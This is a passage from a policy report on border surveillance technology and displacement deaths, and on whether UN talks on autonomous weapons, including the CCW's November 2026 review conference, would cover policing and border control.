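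A later study of 2,746 deaths in Arizona makes this mechanism plausible. Chambers, Boyce and colleagues (2023) found that physical exertion explained the deaths better than air temperature did. More people could therefore die on a route that forces them to climb or walk further, even in milder weather.

It is much harder to say how much of the shift was due to towers. The routes moved after the government had added agents and installed new technology (Undark, 2021). The Binational Migration Institute's *Migrant Deaths in Southern Arizona* (2021) dates this phase of displacement to 2006–2013. By April 2009 the government had also built about 613 miles of fencing and vehicle barriers along the border, under a law that authorised cameras and drones as well (*Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border*). The study is decent evidence that border enforcement as a whole moved people into worse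 terrain, but it covers a single corridor, so it cannot separate the effect of cameras from that of fences or patrols.

Petra Molnar, a researcher who has documented border technology for eight years, makes the same accusation about Europe. Molnar (2026), in *The Racial Necrotechnics That Lead to Death By Design at Automated Borders*, describes the grave of Sumaya Mohammadi, a 28-year-old Afghan woman, near Greece's Evros border with Turkey. Molnar writes that infrared cameras, drones and sensors push people like Mohammadi into terrain where "the environment itself does the killing". A single death cannot establish that pattern, but if Molnar is right, border technology can cause deaths without a weapon, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent them.

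#### Do they help?

Border authorities blame smugglers for the deaths and say they need surveillance to find and save people. Surveillance could save people even if the displacement theory is true, since a tower might help agents rescue some of the people who walk past it while driving others further out. CBP says it judges the technology on detection, coordination of the response, agents' safety and "mission outcomes", none of which clearly includes a count of rescues.

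The evidence on arrests is also weak. GAO found in 2017 that CBP's data on when technology had led to an arrest were unreliable, and agents told the MIT Technology Review reporters that recording this remained a low priority. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found that integrated fixed towers had a negative effect on apprehensions, according to a correction that EFF added to a 2024 article. The towers may have worked badly, or people may have seen them and gone around them, which would fit the displacement theory.

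Many surveillance towers have broken down. According to a leaked Border Patrol memo from 2024, 30 per cent of the cameras in one older system were out of service, and the agents' union complained that dead cameras put officers at risk (Reason, 2024). CBP officials told GAO that availability had improved since February 2025 because of spare parts and upgrades. GAO also reports that the existing towers met all three official performance requirements, which cover detection, availability and data transmission but not whether agents respond to a detection.

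### From watching to firing

Surveillance towers already have much of the equipment an armed tower would need. They detect, classify and track people, often in remote places with few witnesses. The shortage of agents might tempt an agency to automate the response as well as the search.

A shortage of agents is a weak reason to arm a surveillance tower. The Border Patrol's job is to stop people and take them into custody, which a gun on a mast cannot do. Crossing a border without permission does not threaten anyone's life, so police standards on force would almost never allow a tower to shoot. Even a tower that recognised people perfectly would have the wrong target profile, because being a person near a border is not grounds for force. CBP's requirements for the programme do not currently mention weapons, and GAO reports that it will not acquire capabilities beyond those of its existing towers.

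Border agencies seem more likely to arm drones with less-lethal weapons than to put guns on towers, because this would require fewer changes. A tower could detect a group and send a drone to hold them with pepper spray or a Taser until agents arrived. An agency could present this as a way to avoid shooting anyone, and perhaps even as a rescue measure, since it would stop people before they walked further into the desert. Even if an agent had to approve each use at first, the pressure to drop that requirement would grow with the number of alerts, and agents already cannot keep up with the alerts they get. This scenario is speculative, but the campaigners' insistence on covering less-lethal weapons looks most useful here.

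South Korea put a sentry robot with sensors and a gun on its border with North Korea, though the robot needed a human order to fire. This shows that such a machine can be built and that a government will put one on a border where it sees a military threat. However, the demilitarized zone separates two armies, and the law of war would let soldiers fire on an attacking force. People who cross from Mexico into the United States to look for work or claim asylum are civilians, and the same law would forbid attacking them even in a war.

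The comparison would become more worrying if a government treated migration as a military matter. The Pentagon has moved money in that direction, redirecting $1.74 billion to support operations at the southern border between the start of fiscal year 2025 and early 2026 and transferring another $608 million through its counter-drug account, according to GAO's *DOD Used Multiple Strategies to Fund Operations* (2026). But military funding does not create an armed conflict at the border, and soldiers who took over the Border Patrol's work would still have to follow the police standards.

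## Policing and borders in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Police standards already forbid most of what an armed tower or drone might do to people crossing a border. The campaigners' third premise is that these standards are not enough and that states need a new treaty. States have held their main talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which deals with war. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years working on an instrument about autonomous weapons, but even a binding instrument would probably leave out ordinary policing and border control.

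### A treaty about war

Article 1 of the CCW originally applied the treaty to wars between states and some wars against colonial rule or foreign occupation. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars for countries that accept the amendment, but excluded "internal disturbances and tensions", such as riots and isolated acts of violence.

Under Article 1, whether a CCW instrument applies depends on the situation, regardless of who is using the weapon. An instrument would cover a border guard who fights an invading army, and soldiers who police an occupied town, because the treaty applies during occupation. It would not cover the same border guard watching for migrants in peacetime, or a riot squad at a demonstration.

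In Haiti, the instrument would apply only if the fight against the gangs is an armed conflict, which is disputed. Oddly, suspected gang members would gain its protection only in a conflict where the state could lawfully attack many of them.

The exclusion is only a default, because Article 1 also lets protocols adopted since 2002 set a different scope. States could therefore write a protocol that covers the police, but they would have to adopt it by consensus.

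### What the expert group wrote

In the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the CCW's expert group, the definition of an autonomous weapon began with the phrase "Within the scope of the application of the CCW". The phrase was in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. The draft did not mention police, borders or human rights law.

Parts of the draft would suit policing well. Its definition included weapons that only injure people, so it would cover a robot that fired rubber bullets by itself. The draft also called for human control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law), which left some room for human rights law.

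The talks seem to have left less room for policing and borders by September 2026, when the group adopted its final report. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then described the purpose of human control as compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. A rule worded this way would not cover a police raid in peacetime, even though human rights law also applies in armed conflict. Russia, the United Kingdom, Austria and China commented on the report at that meeting, and none of them mentioned police or borders. The United Kingdom praised the CCW for grounding the discussion in humanitarian law.

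The events around the talks had a similar focus. During the group's last session, the UN's disarmament research institute ran workshops on realistic uses of autonomous weapons, all set in international or civil wars. Stop Killer Robots held a lunchtime event on "humanitarian and rights concerns unaddressed", according to the UN disarmament office's programme (UNODA, 2026). Eleven years earlier, Amnesty International had complained at the CCW that delegates were widely overlooking police use of these weapons.

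The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made the most useful proposal for policing. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warned that if anyone developed autonomous weapons that target people, states might use them in law enforcement, probably in breach of human rights law. It asked the group to prohibit developing or using such weapons "in all circumstances" if they are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or if their target profile represents people. The wording about presence, proximity or contact echoes the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

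A ban like this could protect people from police weapons without mentioning the police, because if armies could not develop weapons that target people, they would have none to pass on to the police. But this protection would work only if police weapons came from armies. Campus Guardian Angel developed its drones for schools, and a treaty confined to war would not obviously stop such a company from making an autonomous version.

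Several states wanted the text to do less. Austria complained in September that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the final version left out important paragraphs. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's closing session, Turkey stated for the record its understanding that the references to human control set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law.

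### What human rights bodies have said

The UN's human rights experts have dealt with policing much more directly. In 2010 Philip Alston, then special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked the General Assembly to consider the implications of robotic technologies, "especially but not limited to" their uses in warfare. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* collects the relevant passages from his reports and those of his successor, Christof Heyns. In 2013 Heyns told the Assembly that some states might want armed drones for border patrols, crowd control and operations against organised crime. Haiti's government has since used such drones, operated by people, against organised crime.

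A year later Heyns, in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, asked the UN Human Rights Council to stay engaged with autonomous weapons. In 2016 he explained that other UN bodies have an important role in dealing with weapons and armed conflict, but not the same role in domestic law enforcement. He wrote that there would be "a clear protection gap" if the Council ignored the weapons there, and the CCW's later work supports his argument.

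Also in 2016, Heyns and Maina Kiai, the special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, published joint recommendations on how authorities should manage demonstrations. They called for a ban on autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control, and said police should use remotely controlled force only with the greatest caution. The second recommendation is more relevant to the weapons police have now.

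The Human Rights Committee, an expert body that interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has addressed autonomous weapons in two of its general comments:

- General Comment 36 (2019), on the right to life, says that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement, in war or in peace, unless someone has first shown that using them would respect the right to life. Human Rights Watch relies on it heavily.
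- General Comment 37 (2020), on peaceful assembly, says that police must never use fully autonomous weapons during an assembly.

The first comment covers every setting but is conditional. If a government were convinced that its police robot was safer than an officer, it could argue that the robot met the condition. The second has no such exception, but it would not help someone stopped at a border or caught up in a drug raid. It also describes the forbidden weapons as able to use lethal force, so a government might argue that it does not cover a machine that fires tear gas.

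The comments are not legally binding, but the covenant they interpret binds the states that have joined it. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said that it would give great weight to the committee's interpretations but was not obliged to follow them. A government that sent an autonomous weapon to a demonstration would therefore be in a weak legal position, but its opponents would still have to show that it had breached the covenant itself.

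Human rights bodies do not always separate armies from police as the CCW does. A 2025 report to the UN Human Rights Council on new military technologies included security forces in its definition of the "military domain".

UN experts have said less about borders than about demonstrations. In 2020, E. Tendayi Achiume, then special rapporteur on racism, warned about predictive models trained on discriminatory data, including in immigration, but she was discussing digital technology in general. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch has predicted that autonomous weapons will spread to border control, Common Dreams reported. The right to life protects migrants and demonstrators equally, but only demonstrators have a specific rule in General Comment 37.

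### The General Assembly

The General Assembly would be an easier place to discuss policing. Every UN member has a vote there, none has a veto, and the Assembly can take up any use of force. In a 2024 report, Secretary-General António Guterres described the Assembly as the most inclusive body and noted its "wide substantive scope", according to *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*. He also called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that must not be crossed", a principle that covers police use too.

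The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023, and it held consultations in New York in May 2025. Human Rights Watch lists the Assembly among the UN bodies that have stressed the threat these weapons pose to human rights law. In October 2026, another resolution received support from 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

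Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and a government can vote for one without wanting a treaty to restrict its own police, so that vote does not establish support for regulating police weapons. Human Rights Watch counts at least 129 countries in favour of a binding treaty, but the count does not show how many of them want the treaty to apply outside war.

Russia opposes moving the talks out of the CCW, and told the September preparatory meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in any other forum would be counterproductive. The CCW works by consensus and its default scope excludes policing, so keeping the talks there makes a binding rule on police use unlikely.

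### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how that effort failed. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but news reports give the same outcome.

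Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, but a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Over the following days, its supporters gave up more and more of it to win over Russia and the United States. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

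Under the final decision, states will develop an instrument by consensus, and an expert group will report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States had asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. In March, ThePrint carried a Reuters report that Washington and Moscow both opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient. Stanciuc also relays a claim by two EU diplomats that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted binding rules. South Korea's position is especially relevant to border control because it put an armed sentry robot on its own border.

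The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but conceded that it could be seen positively or negatively. The positive view has some merit, because the experts' previous mandate was to produce only "elements" of an instrument, and their new one is to produce the instrument itself. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", which is also fair, since any one state can still stop the instrument from becoming binding.

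The choice between "negotiate" and "elaborate" probably made little difference to police and border forces. Treaty supporters wanted a CCW protocol, and one compromise draft described its task as specifying and codifying humanitarian law. The final decision also places the instrument under humanitarian law. Even if Russia had given way, states would probably have spent the next two years negotiating a treaty about war rather than policing or border control.

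### Should a treaty cover the police?

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to require meaningful human control over the "use of force", a phrase chosen because it covers law enforcement as well as war. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any that operate without such control. It would still allow police some uses. A border force could presumably run an automatic system against hostile drones, as long as people kept meaningful control over it.

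The practical argument against including policing and border control in a treaty is that a narrower one would be easier to agree. Some governments that accept limits on their armies may resent foreign rules about their police, and interior ministries would have to join talks that diplomats and defence officials have run until now.

Human Rights Watch wants to move the negotiations to a body that decides by vote, so that no single state can block them. The CCW's record supports this, because more than a decade of talks there on the narrower subject of war has not produced a binding rule. Leaving out the police did not secure Russia's agreement, since Russia would not accept negotiations even on a treaty about war. But a treaty that also covers policing could still drive away governments that would have joined one limited to war, and their support matters more once negotiators have given up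 on Russia's.

The main military powers might also stay out of a treaty adopted by vote. The General Assembly used a vote to launch the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Their absence matters more for armies than for police, because an army may refuse to give up a weapon that its enemies are keeping, while a police force has no foreign rival to match. However, the governments most willing to sign may be the least likely to use such weapons on their own people.

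Opponents of a broad treaty can also argue that human rights law already governs the police, and more strictly than any likely treaty would. This is mostly right about the use of force itself, but human rights law is less useful before anyone has used the weapon. Courts usually apply the right to life after somebody has died, whereas the treaty Human Rights Watch proposes would also ban development and production. It would give officials and manufacturers a rule they could apply in advance, in place of a judgement about whether each machine could meet the police standards.

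The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it for riot control. An autonomous weapons treaty confined to war could similarly leave police able to use weapons that soldiers may not use in battle, although human rights law would still restrict what the police did. Supporters of a narrow treaty can point out that nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention with this exception in it. They could also add a clause to their own treaty saying that it does not authorise any police use. That would prevent governments from citing the treaty as permission, but it would not stop companies from building the weapons.

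The best argument for a broad treaty may be that it would apply without anyone having to decide whether a country is at war. In Haiti, for example, where that question is legally disputed, a requirement of human control over all force would apply either way. A government could adopt that requirement for its own police without a treaty, but it would need other countries' cooperation to stop foreign manufacturers from producing the weapons.
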